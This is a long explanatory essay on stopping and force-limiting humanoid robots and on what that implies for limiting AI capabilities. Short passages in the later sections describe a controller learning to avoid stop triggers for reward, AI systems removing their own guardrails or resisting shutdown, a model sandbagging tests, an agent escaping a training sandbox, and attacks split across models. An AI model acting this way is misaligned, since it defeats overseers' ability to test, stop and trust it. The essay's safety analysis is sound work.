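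These events suggest that humanoids bring hazards that a fixed arm doesn't have, such as falls and leg swings. But the percentages don't show how often humanoids hurt people, because Wen selected videos in which the robot and any nearby people were clearly visible, and nobody knows how many hours the robots ran without incident. The events also come from demonstrations and research, not from injury records.

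Some of the danger comes from the robot trying to stay upright. Wen lists a rapid recovery movement of the torso among the typical warning signs of an arm or torso strike. In the videos, a small slip of the foot typically became a fall onto a person in about 1.2 seconds. Fukaya's distracted participants needed most of that time to press a button, so someone busy with other work would have very little time to step away.

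### Full strength only when nobody is near

A robot could use its full strength when it is alone and limit its force when someone approaches, but it would need to detect people reliably. Generative Bionics, an Italian company, is building a humanoid with a skin that senses proximity and force. The company plans its first shipyard tests for early 2027. Digit 5 also detects people nearby, but responds by stopping or sitting down.

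Suppose each hand may push with at most 50 newtons near people, the limit for ISO's weaker class of robots. Two hands can then hold about 10 kilograms. If someone walks up while the robot is holding 22.7 kilograms, it cannot reduce its force to that limit without dropping the load. If it needs 2 seconds to put the load down first, and the person walks at 1.6 metres per second, it has to detect them at least 3.2 metres away.

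This approach also shares the main weakness of protective stops, because one missed detection leaves the person next to a robot that is operating at full strength. Rachman and colleagues point out that a robot that acts as intended 99 per cent of the time still makes 100 mistakes in 10,000 movements. Systems that control when a robot can use its full strength have to be far more reliable than that.

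A rule that reduces a robot's strength when someone is close doesn't suit care work, because a robot that lifts people needs its strength when it is close to them. The limit then has to depend on the task, and software has to judge whether the task is really under way. A safer version might let a carer unlock the extra strength by holding down a switch, like the enabling device used when programming an industrial robot. This works in a hospital, but not for someone living alone who needs help getting out of bed.

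Weakening the arms also does nothing about falls. The legs still need their full strength to hold the robot up, and a robot with weak arms may be worse at catching itself.

### Full strength only in slow motion

A robot could also be strong only while it moves slowly. Its blows would then be mild, and it could still hold heavy loads, because holding a load in place requires force but no speed. Designers can partly build this limit into the hardware, since a high gear ratio makes a joint strong and slow.

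Moving slowly gives a collision detector more time to react, but doesn't by itself prevent a dangerous squeeze. In the earlier example of a trapped hand, the force rose from 100 to 175 newtons before the arm reacted. At a tenth of that arm's speed, 0.01 metres per second, the force would rise only to 107.5 newtons, within the 140-newton limit. But if the detector failed, the slow arm would still exceed the limit less than 0.2 seconds after first touching the hand.

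Heavy loads cause another difficulty. If a robot slowly lowers a 22.7-kilogram box onto someone's hand and then relaxes its arms, the box can press on the hand with up to 223 newtons. To free the hand, the robot has to lift the box again, which requires all the strength that a force limit would remove.

The bigger problem is balance. A humanoid that slips has to move its legs, and often its arms and torso, quickly and forcefully to stay upright. A designer who forbids these movements makes falls more likely, and a falling robot can exceed the speed limit set for its motors. Allowing high force only at low speed therefore suits a robot on a stable base much better than one on two legs.

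### Strong robots and weak robots

Companies can use strong robots where there are no people and weak robots among people, instead of building one machine that is sometimes strong. Factories already do this with fenced industrial robots and collaborative arms, and Agility's earlier Digit models worked behind barriers. The weak robots never exert high force, so they don't need sensors to determine when high force is safe.

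This arrangement is less flexible. Someone has to set up a place where the strong robots can leave things for the weak ones, and Agility's chief business officer, Daniel Diez, argues that a warehouse can't put walls around each of 150 robots. A barrier around a whole area takes less space than one around each robot, but people have to stay out of that area. A home may not have room for a second robot, let alone a separate area for it. A weak home robot could still fold laundry, clear a table and carry light shopping, but it couldn't lift a person who has fallen.

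Weak motors also don't make a tall robot harmless when it falls. In the toppling example, a robot 1.8 metres tall would have to weigh less than about 1.4 kilograms to keep the blow to the chest within ISO's limit. No useful humanoid will be that light. Designers can make the robot shorter or put its arms on a heavy wheeled base. Claims Journal notes that humanoids with legs are a bigger risk near people than similar machines with wheels. But the wheeled version can't climb stairs, and climbing stairs is one of the main reasons to give a robot legs.

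The remaining option is to keep people far enough away that the robot can't fall on them. A robot 1.8 metres tall can land on anyone within about 1.8 metres of its feet, or further if it stumbles forward or stretches out its arms. Warehouses have room to keep that much floor clear, but kitchens usually don't, so people who share a kitchen with a legged robot depend on it staying upright.

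## What a stop does to a robot that must balance, compared with a force limit

A legged robot needs power to stay upright, but an ordinary emergency stop ends by cutting that power. Aaron Prather of the standards body ASTM International told MIT Technology Review that cutting power with the red button stops a traditional robot but would probably make a humanoid fall over, which may be the greater danger.

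### Why cutting the power is not safe

An industrial arm needs no energy to stay in place once its brakes lock. Machinery safety standards rely on this and treat a machine without power as safe. A humanoid's motors, sensors and software, however, have to keep working to maintain its safe state. Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026) call this mismatch between the standards and legged robots the "fail-passive gap" in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*.

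A standing humanoid behaves roughly like a pole balanced on its end. If it leans slightly, gravity pulls it further over, and the robot has to correct the lean by pushing with its feet or taking a step. A rigid pole 1.8 metres tall that starts 2 degrees off vertical reaches 30 degrees in about 1.2 seconds. A robot without power may fall sooner because its knees give way.

Walking makes a stop harder because the robot also has to get rid of its forward motion. To come to rest in one step, it must put its foot far enough ahead to catch itself. Robotics researchers call this spot the capture point, and in the simplest model its distance ahead of the robot's centre of mass is

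x = v·√(h/g)

Here v is the walking speed, h is the height of the centre of mass and g is the acceleration due to gravity. If the centre of mass is 0.9 metres above the floor, the foot has to land 30 centimetres ahead at 1 metre per second and 76 centimetres ahead at 2.5 metres per second. A robot that can't reach that far needs several steps to stop.

Ding and colleagues point out that a robot generally can't stop while one foot is in the air, so it has to finish the step first. Braking too hard can also tip it over. A faster stop is nearly always safer with an industrial arm, but a humanoid that stops too abruptly may fall on the person the stop was meant to protect.

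### Three ways to stop without falling

The first alternative is a category 1 stop, in which the robot brakes under power and then switches off. The power, motors, joint sensors and balance software all have to work until the robot is at rest. The robot also has to end in a posture it can hold without power, because it collapses if it switches off while standing.

Sitting or kneeling solves that problem, because once the robot is down, nothing has to keep working to hold it up. Pras Velagapudi, chief technology officer of Agility Robotics, told MIT Technology Review that Digit gets a set time to reach a safe state, and may drop what it is carrying and go down on all fours before it shuts off. But getting down takes time and a clear patch of floor, and a dropped load can land on someone's foot.

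The robot can also stand still under power. It can do this quickly and without letting go of its load, but everything that keeps it upright must continue to work until somebody restarts it or helps it down. If someone pressed the stop button because the software was malfunctioning, the stop may depend on that same software.

Keeping a robot standing under power also fits poorly with the existing rules. Ding and colleagues tentatively compare it to a category 1 stop, but by the usual definitions, a robot that keeps its power on after stopping has made a category 2 stop, which ISO doesn't accept as an emergency stop.

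### How reliably can a humanoid stop?

Ding and colleagues at Siemens built a work cell for a Unitree G1 humanoid with a light curtain, an emergency stop button and a safety controller that sends the stop command by radio. They could use established methods to assess everything up to the robot. In a comparable Siemens system for ordinary machines, the last component is a pair of switches that cut the power, which fail dangerously about 1.45 times in a billion hours. In the humanoid cell, the robot's balance controller takes the place of those switches, and nobody has established how often it fails.

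The robot took between 0.3 and 1 second to stop, and the whole chain took about 1.1 seconds in the worst case. The researchers also interrupted the radio link in four ways, three times each, and the robot came to a balanced standstill within 1.3 seconds every time. This shows that a lost signal need not cause a fall. However, twelve successes in a row are compatible with a true failure rate of about 20 per cent, so they are weak evidence that the robot meets the very low failure rates that safety standards require.

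Long, Abbeel and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test in *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value*. They trained a policy solely to bring a G1 to a stand, and started it in simulation from 179,650 moments in recordings of human movement. It succeeded in 96.4 per cent of them. The success rate was above 94 per cent at speeds below 2 metres per second, and fell between 2 and 3.

Because some stops are bound to fail, Long and colleagues also trained two networks to predict whether the robot can still stop without falling. The robot attempts the stop only if both networks have predicted success for five control steps in a row, or a tenth of a second. Otherwise it goes into a damping mode, in which the joints resist movement but no longer hold the robot up. In one set of simulations, 797 stops failed, and the networks had wrongly approved 31 of them. They also rejected 1,491 of the 15,364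 stops that would have worked, so the robot would have fallen unnecessarily in about one in ten of those cases. That may be acceptable for protecting the robot, but an unnecessary fall is a hazard to anyone nearby.

The researchers triggered stops on the real robot near the most difficult moment of five movements, 30 times each. The stop failed in 6 of 120 attempts for the four easier movements and in 28 of 30 for the hardest. These counts are approximate because the researchers hadn't recorded the robot's pose and had to infer the failures from the networks' readings. But a failure rate of around 5 per cent on the easier movements is far too high if the stop is a person's only protection.

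A robot can also stop dangerously without losing its balance. Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, studied a G1 that picks up an object from a conveyor and carries it away. Its stop routine brings the robot upright with its arms in a set position, but ignores the robot's surroundings. Most unsafe stops happened while the robot was picking up or putting down the object. Its legs weren't moving, but its arms hit something on the way to their final position. They could presumably also hit a person leaning over the conveyor.

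Sun and colleagues trained a monitor to detect such moments, so that the robot can stop before it reaches a state where stopping is unsafe. In five runs of the real robot, the monitor detected 94.1 per cent of the unsafe states but wrongly flagged 30 per cent of the safe ones. With a stricter threshold, it detected over 99 per cent of unsafe states in simulation. Sun and colleagues argue that this satisfies SIL 2, one of the reliability grades for industrial safety systems.

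That conclusion seems premature. Three of the same researchers, including Ding, wrote in the Siemens paper five months later that a monitor trained on data doesn't by itself provide the evidence needed for certification. Accuracy in simulation doesn't measure how often the sensors or computer fail. The monitor also recognised only 74.7 per cent of unsafe states on an unusually grippy floor.

### How Digit's safety system changed

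Agility Robotics has had to solve these problems for customers. The company's *Built for the Real World* describes how it changed Digit's safety system as the robot moved from the laboratory into warehouses and factories.

By the third generation of Agility's Digit robot, the only safety function was a remote emergency stop, which someone had to press in time. Agility then added a safety controller outside the robot. But if communication with the robot failed, Digit fell over, which created a danger the company had not accounted for.

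Agility doesn't explain the fall in detail, but the likely cause is a common safety rule that stops a machine when it loses the safety signal. When an industrial arm stops unnecessarily, the factory loses a few minutes of production. But if the same rule cuts the power to a humanoid, any break in the connection can make it fall.

The next version carried its safety controller on board, a small industrial computer, separate from the main one, that steps in if the main software has a bug or makes a bad decision. Agility also added a hand-held control unit for the customer's staff and a category 1 stop, which lets Digit come to a controlled stop if it loses the connection. The Robot Report's *Agility Robotics shows off latest advances for Digit humanoid* (2025) gives the controller's reliability as performance level d, the level that most strong industrial robots need. This rating covers the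 safety controller's functions, but getting down without falling still depends on Digit's legs, sensors and balance.

Agility concluded that this still did not guarantee the safety of people near the robot, and kept every Digit at customers' sites behind barriers. The caution was reasonable. MIT Technology Review reports that Digit was moving boxes at a trade fair when it suddenly collapsed, landed face down on the concrete and dropped its container.

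The company's September 2026 model, Digit 5, is meant to work without barriers. It uses several kinds of sensor to look for people. When it detects someone, it moves out of the way, stops or sits down. *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) describes a promotional video in which the robot drops to its knees when a person comes round a corner. Velagapudi says in *New Humanoid Worker Bot Seems to Cower When It Encounters Humans* (Pearl, 2026) that the response depends on the kind of human presence the robot detects. According to Claims Journal, Digit 5 also uses lights and sounds to warn people before it moves.

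Agility calls this cooperative safety, meaning that the robot shares a space with people and protects them by keeping a safe distance. *Agility Launches Digit 5* (Koetsier, 2026) gives the robot's weight as 284 pounds (129 kilograms), about twice the 65 kilograms that MIT Technology Review gives for an earlier Digit. Under ISO's collision model, the highest allowable speed for a 129-kilogram robot walking into someone's chest is about 0.32 metres per second. If the sensors miss a person, neither Digit 5's weight nor its strength is low enough to make contact harmless.

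The system also has to be fast. Someone who comes round a corner 2 metres away at 1.6 metres per second reaches the robot in 1.25 seconds. The much smaller G1 may need 1.1 seconds just to come to a standstill. A promotional video can't show how often Digit 5 gets down in time, or how often it fails to detect someone.

*Agility Robotics Wants To Make 500 Humanoid Robots Safe, Not Just One* (Koetsier, 2026) reports that Agility also announced a partnership with FORT Robotics in October 2026. FORT supplies a portable stop control and systems that give the robot information from beyond its own sensors. Sensors on a wall, for example, could detect a person hidden from the robot around a corner. They also make the robot depend on a connection again, though a robot that can stop by itself should no longer fall when the connection drops. Customers don't get early access to Digit 5 until mid-2027,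 so it has no record yet of working among people.

### The standard for robots that balance

Agility also proposed an international standard for such robots, according to Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations*. The result is ISO 25785-1, which will cover industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay balanced, whether they have legs or wheels. In mid-2026 it was a committee draft, so the committee's experts were still commenting on it. Development began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, according to *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* by Novanta, a company that takes part in the work. That would put publication around mid-2028, after Digit 5 is due to reach customers.

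According to ISO's public summary, the standard will cover all significant hazards of these robots, which could become unstable without power, but the summary contains no specific rules on balance or stopping. Federico Vicentini of Boston Dynamics, who leads the working group writing the standard, told MIT Technology Review that the group wants to standardise the goal and leave the method to the designer. One maker could then have its robot kneel and another have it stand still, as long as both robots reach a safe state.

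This makes sense while designs differ so much, but it doesn't settle how to prove that a robot meets the goal. Prather, in *The Future of Humanoid Standards*, ranks stability as the main safety concern with humanoids. He proposes that organizations such as ASTM define how to measure stability, while ISO sets rules for how robots behave when they lose their balance or meet someone unexpectedly. Without agreed measurements, each manufacturer could define "safe state" differently.

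The standard will not cover homes, medical robots, or dangerous loads such as acids and molten metal. A second part, on installing the robots for particular jobs, will come later.

### Stops and limits, failure by failure

The table compares how stops and force limits perform when a humanoid fails in different ways. "Holds" means the limit still caps how hard the arms can push.

| Failure | Stop | Force limit by control | Limit by construction |
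|---|---|---|---|
| Sensors miss a person | Does not trigger unless someone presses a button | Holds if it is always active | Holds |
| Software fault | Works if a separate controller triggers it and the robot can still balance | Holds if the fault does not affect it | Holds |
| Lost signal | Robot falls or stops safely, depending on the design | Holds if it runs on the robot | Holds |
| Power loss | Robot falls | Motors stop pushing, but the robot falls | Motors stop pushing, but the robot falls |
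| Fall | Too late to prevent it | Does not limit the impact of the robot's weight | Helps only if the robot is very light or low |
| Trapped person | May keep the person trapped | Caps the squeeze while the sensors work | Caps the squeeze |
| Harmful load | Helps if it comes in time | Little help | Little help |
| Controller works against being stopped | Separate hardware can cut the power, but the robot falls | Holds if the controller cannot change it | Holds unless someone alters the robot |

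A controller can work against a stop, as in the last row, without being malicious. If training rewards a policy for every box it delivers, and stops reduce the number of deliveries, the policy may learn to avoid whatever triggers stops, for instance by taking a route where the sensors rarely pick up people.

A controller that has gone wrong makes little difference to stopping an industrial arm, because a switch cuts the power, the brakes close, and no command can keep the arm moving. A humanoid, however, can stop safely only if some controller keeps balancing it. If that controller is the one that has gone wrong, the only choices are to trust it or let the robot fall.

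A separate stop controller avoids part of this problem. Long and colleagues' stop policy takes over from whatever controller was moving the robot and needs no information about that controller's task. If it ran on its own computer and its motor commands had priority, it could take over without any action by the first controller. But the first controller still determines the state in which the stop begins. If it has the robot running at 3 metres per second, even the best stop policy may fail. A monitor like Sun and colleagues' could intervene earlier if it detects the danger.

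A physical limit works regardless of what any controller does, but only if the robot's body stays as it was built. Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson warn that AI systems with access to their own hardware may remove guardrails, and that a physical body may make a system much harder to shut off. A robot with capable hands could in principle swap its own parts, though it could get around a force limit much more easily by picking up a sharp tool.

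### Harm that takes little force

Some of the worst things a household robot could do take very little force. A litre of boiling water weighs about 10 newtons, a fifth of the force that the weakest class of industrial robot may push with. Lifting a one-gram tablet takes a hundredth of a newton. A robot weak enough to be harmless in any collision could still scald a child, leave the gas on or give someone the wrong medicine.

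The physical movement may be almost the same whether it helps or harms. In GRASP Lab's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer*, the roboticist George Pappas gives the example of pouring hot water into a mug or onto someone's hand. Limits on force, speed or energy can't prevent the harmful pour without also preventing the helpful one. Pappas concludes that robots need the judgement to recognise when a reasonable request becomes dangerous because of what is in the room. One defence the researchers propose is giving the AI clearer and more explicit rules.

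A stop can help prevent a scald if it comes before the robot tips the kettle. It is less useful when the robot hands over the wrong tablet, because this looks just like handing over the right one and the harm may appear hours later. Someone has to check the medicine, or fill a locked dispenser so that the robot can reach only the right dose.

Stopping can also make things worse. A robot that freezes beside a lit stove leaves the pan to burn, and one that drops what it is holding before it kneels may spill boiling water over the person the stop was meant to protect. The stop routine could put the pan down first, but that would take longer and depend on more of the software. A stove with its own automatic cut-off is probably better, since it works whatever the robot does.

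Direct contact can do serious harm even at low force if the robot hits the wrong part of the body. Velagapudi gives the example of the throat, where a blow with a fraction of the force needed to carry a 15-kilogram bag could badly injure someone. A force-limited robot therefore still needs some way of keeping its hands away from people's necks.

### What each can do alone, and together

A stop can be enough on its own where people come near only occasionally, the robot has room to stop, and it stays stable when it stops. A fast arm behind a light curtain meets all three conditions. Melonee Wise, formerly Agility's chief product officer, says in Tech Briefs that mobile warehouse robots also stay safe mainly by avoiding contact and stopping when someone gets too close. She thinks this is harder for humanoids, partly because they have to balance.

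A force limit can be enough on its own for a robot on a stable base that handles blunt, harmless things among healthy adults. It can't protect people from a heavy robot that might fall, or from a job that is dangerous at any force.

A stop and a force limit cover some of each other's weaknesses. Suppose an arm moving at 0.1 metres per second traps a hand, and the stop comes half a second late. A strong arm exceeds ISO's 140-newton limit within about 0.02 seconds and keeps squeezing harder for the rest of the half-second. An arm that can push with only 50 newtons stalls after pressing less than a millimetre into the hand. The late stop then causes some discomfort instead of a crushed hand, and rescuers have more time to free the person.

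A stop helps with dangers that a force limit allows, such as a robot that keeps nudging someone towards a staircase. It also lets people end behaviour that nobody foresaw, which matters most when the danger comes from what the robot is doing rather than how hard it pushes.

Limiting a humanoid's speed can also make a stop more likely to work. Ding and colleagues recommend keeping the walking speed within the range from which the robot can recover its balance. Long and colleagues' results suggest staying well below 2 metres per second. A slower robot also needs less room to stop. Neither the limit nor the stop helps if the battery or a leg motor fails while the robot is standing, so a robot near people who can't keep their distance needs a base that stays upright without power.

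## What the robot case implies for limiting the capabilities of AI systems

Chemical engineers were shrinking hazards long before companies let robots work next to people. In 1974, an explosion at a chemical plant in Flixborough, England, killed 28 people. Trevor Kletz, who worked on safety at the chemical company ICI, responded in 1977 with a lecture titled "What You Don't Have, Can't Leak". Kletz asked whether plants needed such large stocks of flammable and toxic material. If a plant holds very little of a dangerous substance, losing all of it would do little harm, whatever caused the leak.

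Engineers call this approach inherently safer design. In a chemical plant, they can keep less of a dangerous substance, replace it with a safer one, use it in a milder form, or simplify the plant. Alfred Nobel used a milder form of nitroglycerine in 1867, when he made dynamite by absorbing it in an inert material. The chemical industry has increasingly tried to eliminate hazards instead of accepting them and designing systems to manage them, according to the National Academies' *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004). Making a robot arm light and weak likewise reduces the hazard itself, in this case the arm's kinetic energy.

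Möller and Hansson (2008), in *Principles of engineering safety*, sorted 24 principles from the safety literature into four groups. Inherently safe design comes first, as it does in ISO's order of measures. Safety reserves add a margin, such as a beam stronger than its expected load requires. Safe fail means that a system does no harm when it breaks down. Procedural safeguards include training and inspections. Möller and Hansson also distinguish risk, where engineers know the probabilities, from uncertainty, where they don't. To judge whether one spare valve is enough, an engineer needs to know how often valves fail, but removing a toxic gas from the plant protects people even from gas leaks that nobody thought of. This is a large part of inherently safe design's appeal for AI, because nobody can calculate how likely an advanced system is to misbehave.

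*On the Safety of Machine Learning* (Varshney and Alemzadeh, 2017) applies the same four groups to machine learning. Its version of inherently safe design is a model that people can interpret and that relies on the causes of an outcome rather than on accidental correlations. For safe fail, it suggests a model that gives no decision when its confidence is low and passes the case to a person. These measures make a model's decisions easier to check, but they don't weaken the model as a small motor weakens a robot's arm, so limiting capabilities needs a separate argument.

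### The argument by analogy

Force limits protect people from a robot arm because four conditions hold:

1. The harm has a threshold that researchers can measure.
2. One physical quantity bounds the harm, whatever the arm's controller is trying to do.
3. Engineers can enforce the bound separately from the controller.
4. Useful work fits under the bound.

If the same conditions hold for an AI system, limiting its capabilities should protect people even if its developers have misjudged its goals. But these conditions are much harder to meet when the system acts by writing text and code or sending commands to other software.

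### A threshold for harm

The Mainz volunteers pressed a button when the plunger began to hurt. Researchers can't run a similar experiment to find out how much help with making a pathogen is harmless, because the help may show no effect until someone uses it to cause an outbreak.

The threshold also depends on who receives the information. A page of laboratory advice may be useless to a beginner but give a trained biologist the one step they were missing. People's pain thresholds vary too, and the Mainz researchers measured by how much, but nobody has measured how much the threshold for dangerous information varies between people.

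Some digital harms do have thresholds. If a web shop can handle 1,000 requests a second, an AI agent that sends 10 won't overload it. A company also knows roughly how much money it can afford to lose to a faulty purchasing agent.

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman want a much broader threshold. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do. That is a sensible concern, but Altman and Brockman don't say where the first limit should be.

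### Looking for a unit

A robot arm carrying 0.13 joules can't put more than that into a trapped hand unless its motors keep pushing, whatever program moves the arm. In AI, the nearest candidate for a unit like the joule is perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposes it as a shared metric for safety standards. His *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) argues that developers mostly harness an intelligence that comes from training a model to predict a very large body of data.

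A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. If the N tokens that actually came next had probabilities p₁ to p_N, then

perplexity = exp(−(1/N)·Σ ln pᵢ)

A model that always gives the correct token a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10. If that probability rises to one in five, the perplexity falls to 5, so a lower perplexity means a better model.

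A model's perplexity depends on how it splits up the text. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, each giving it a total log probability of −200. If one splits the passage into 100 tokens, its perplexity is exp(2), or about 7.4. If the other splits it into 80, its perplexity is exp(2.5), or about 12.2. Developers can correct for this by averaging over characters instead of tokens. Differences in training data are harder to correct for. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) expects both problems to make regulation difficult.

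A more serious problem is that perplexity measures only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Mowshowitz finds little difference between the scores OpenAI published for GPT-4 and for GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. Nearly all the progress in between came from training after pretraining and from models that reason before they answer. A perplexity limit that barely allowed GPT-4 would therefore also have allowed something close to GPT-5.2.

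Mowshowitz also quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, who observes that nobody predicted which capabilities would appear at which score. An engineer can calculate the force of a robot arm's blow from its speed and mass before building it, but no similar formula converts a model's perplexity into the damage the model could do.

Perplexity may still be useful for tracking progress, and Mowshowitz wants every leading company to publish its scores. A cap on perplexity would also be harder to get around than a cap on computing power, because developers keep finding ways to train better models with the same amount of computing. But perplexity alone doesn't show what a system can do to someone, just as the mass of a robot's arm affects the force of its blow but doesn't fully determine it.

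Measuring how much a system outputs doesn't work either, because a command that deletes every file in a folder is about as short as one that lists them.

### Small actions and many systems

A gentle push from a robot does no damage, and the flesh usually recovers before the next one, but stolen data accumulates. Suppose a company lets each of its AI agents send at most 1 gigabyte a day out of its network. One agent would need 1,000 days to steal a 1-terabyte file, but 1,000 agents could each take a different piece and finish in a day. A company can run thousands of copies of the same model, whereas only a few robots can fit around one person.

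An attacker can also split a harmful task between models. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) showed that an attacker can give the difficult but innocent-looking parts to a strong model that refuses harmful requests, and the rest to a weaker model that doesn't refuse. Testing each model separately would miss this.

### Enforcing a limit from outside

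A robot's motors are separate from the software that commands them, so a designer can weaken the arm without changing the software. In an AI system, the capability is in the same neural network that chooses the actions. Developers can limit that network during training or limit what it can access afterwards.

Training can limit what an AI system is able to do, much as a small motor limits a robot's force, but the limit from training is easier to undo. The same model can do more when someone gives it better tools or more time to reason, and anyone who has a copy of its weights (the numbers that the network learned) can train it further.

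Limits on access include permissions and sandboxes, which are closed computing environments for running untrusted software. These are separate from the model's neural network, just as safety filters are separate from a robot's learned policy. A robot arm can't search for a flaw in its slip clutch, but a model that is good at finding software flaws may find one in its sandbox. Constantin reports that OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026 after an AI agent escaped from a training sandbox. A software barrier that was strong enough for one model may therefore be too weak for the next.

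### The same skill for good and bad ends

A weak arm is good enough for packing cosmetics or handling test tubes, and companies have plenty of such work. But many of the most valuable uses of AI need the same skills as the most dangerous ones. A model that finds security flaws can help a software company fix them or a criminal exploit them. Household robots have a similar problem when they pour boiling water, but it affects only some of their tasks, while for a general-purpose model it affects much of what customers pay for.

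The overlap is smaller in narrow jobs. An AI system that sorts invoices doesn't need to know virology or send messages to strangers.

So none of the four conditions holds for AI capability in general. But each holds for some harms and tasks, and researchers have proposed several limits that rely on only part of the analogy.

### Stunting and low stakes

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom discusses "stunting", which means limiting an AI system's intellectual abilities or its access to information, for example by running it on slow hardware. He warns that a system stunted too little might find a way to make itself more intelligent, but stunting it too much would leave it no smarter than ordinary software.

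Experience since then suggests there is a useful range in between, because AI models have done much valuable work without taking control of anything. Nobody knows where that range ends. A robot designer knows that a 50-newton push is well below what breaks a bone and can leave a margin, but OpenAI's proposed limits are a form of stunting without a known margin.

In *Low-Stakes Alignment* (2021), the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano calls a situation low-stakes if no single decision or small group of decisions matters much, so that people can collect new data and retrain the system before its mistakes add up to serious harm. Developers then don't have to guarantee good behaviour in every case, but they still need to be able to recognise bad behaviour when they review it.

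Simple arithmetic shows whether a setting qualifies:

worst loss = loss per action × actions per day × days until someone corrects the system

Suppose an AI agent can place up to 200 orders a day, worth at most $50 each, and someone checks them once a week. The worst loss is 50 × 200 × 7, or $70,000. Checking every day would reduce it to $10,000, and so would a limit of about $7 per order. The limit and the check work together, much as limiting a robot's force leaves more time for a late stop to help.

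The formula fails if one action can do irreversible harm. Nobody can take back a published password or toxin recipe, so the time until the next check no longer matters. The formula also fails if the system can hide its mistakes from the person checking.

### Arguing that a system is unable to do harm

Developers of dangerous technology often have to make a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Clymer and colleagues set out the main kinds of argument for AI in *Safety Cases* (2024). The simplest, inability, is that the system could not cause a catastrophe even if it tried. Once that stops being true, developers have to argue that their controls would prevent a catastrophe, or that the system can be trusted not to cause one. For very powerful systems, they may have to rely on the judgement of other AI systems.

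An inability argument is the closest thing in AI to a robot's contact test. Testers give the model tools and extra training and try to get it to do something dangerous. If it fails despite their best efforts, it probably can't do so in ordinary use either.

The comparison with the contact test also shows two weaknesses in testing what a model can do. A robot arm hits the measuring device as hard as it would hit a person, but a model might recognise a test and deliberately perform badly. A model may also fail only because the testers weren't skilled enough, since users sometimes discover abilities that the developer missed.

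The argument also becomes weaker as models improve. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic believe their companies can no longer safely release their most powerful internal models. Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models, the most advanced ones, until its software for detecting misuse improves. The company probably thinks these models could do serious harm without better detection, since otherwise it would have little reason to wait.

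### Removing dangerous knowledge

Developers can also remove dangerous material from a model's training text, so that the model never learns it and can't reveal it. This follows Kletz's advice almost literally.

In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed text related to biological threats from the training data and trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on the rest. The models' other abilities barely declined. The researchers then tried to teach the models the missing material, using up to 300 million tokens of relevant text. The filtered models resisted this much better than models that had learned the material and then received safety training. But the filtered models could still use dangerous information if it was included in their input, for example by a search tool.

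In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. In their largest models, the filtering reduced medical ability as much as a 7,000-fold cut in computing power would have. It also worked better in larger models than in smaller ones, which is encouraging because the most dangerous models are likely to be large.

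These results are the best evidence that a capability limit can resemble a limit by construction. They apply to knowledge that developers can separate from the rest, such as the details of particular pathogens. Removing text would probably be a much harder way to make a model bad at planning, persuasion or finding security flaws, since these skills draw on general reasoning and on knowledge that users want. The medical example also shows a drawback, because a model without medical knowledge is little use to a doctor.

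### Why limits are attractive anyway

Despite their gaps, these proposals share a substantial advantage with a weak motor. A system that really lacks an ability can't cause harm with it, whether the risk comes from a bad goal, a programming error or a criminal who steals the model. Developers don't have to know the system's goals, which matters because today's methods for shaping those goals are imperfect.

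Altman and Brockman go further, warning that people may be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI, one that pursues exactly the goals they intended, if it is far beyond human understanding. On this view, better alignment reduces the need to limit an AI's capabilities but doesn't remove that need.

Limiting what a system can do is not a good reason to drop other protections. Hansson makes this point in *Safe Design* (2006) with the *Titanic*, whose watertight compartments did not justify carrying too few lifeboats. A developer who removes virology from a model's training data still has to monitor the model and be able to shut it down, in case removing the data limits the model less than expected.

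### The pressure to raise a limit

In chemistry, the safer choice is often also the more profitable one. A plant that holds less of a dangerous substance needs smaller equipment, so plants reduced their stocks in large part to cut costs. Robot makers lose some output to force limits, but a factory that needs more strength can put a bigger robot behind a fence.

AI companies have much stronger reasons to exceed a limit. Each increase in capability opens up new markets, and a company that holds back may lose them to a rival. Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and advertising a potential market of $30 trillion when its chief executive called for slower progress. OpenAI says its pause in September put it at a real competitive disadvantage, and argues for shared rules so that cautious companies don't fall behind.

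Limits on AI capabilities are also less stable than limits on a robot's force. A robot's force limit depends on what the human body can withstand, which stays the same however fast a company wants its robots to move. OpenAI's proposed limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. This is reasonable in principle, but it gives every company a reason to argue that its safeguards are already good enough to justify looser limits. The proposal doesn't specify who would check such claims or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

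### Limiting the pace by law

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for slower growth in capabilities so that risk prevention could keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) proposed five principles for legislation, three of which deal with risk assessments, outside testing and independent evaluators inside the companies. It rejected a complete pause as neither feasible nor desirable.

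The other two limit capability more directly. The first is a waiting period before a company may use a much more capable model to help develop the next one. VandeHei and Allen give this period as 60 to 90 days. The second is a set of capability thresholds. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, explains that these would block the training or deployment of models unless safety and security improve to match.

A waiting period slows the growth of capability without capping it. It is more like slowing a robot's arm so that a stop has time to work than like limiting the arm's force, and it helps only if people use the extra time well. The thresholds are closer to a force limit, though the permitted level of capability rises as safeguards improve.

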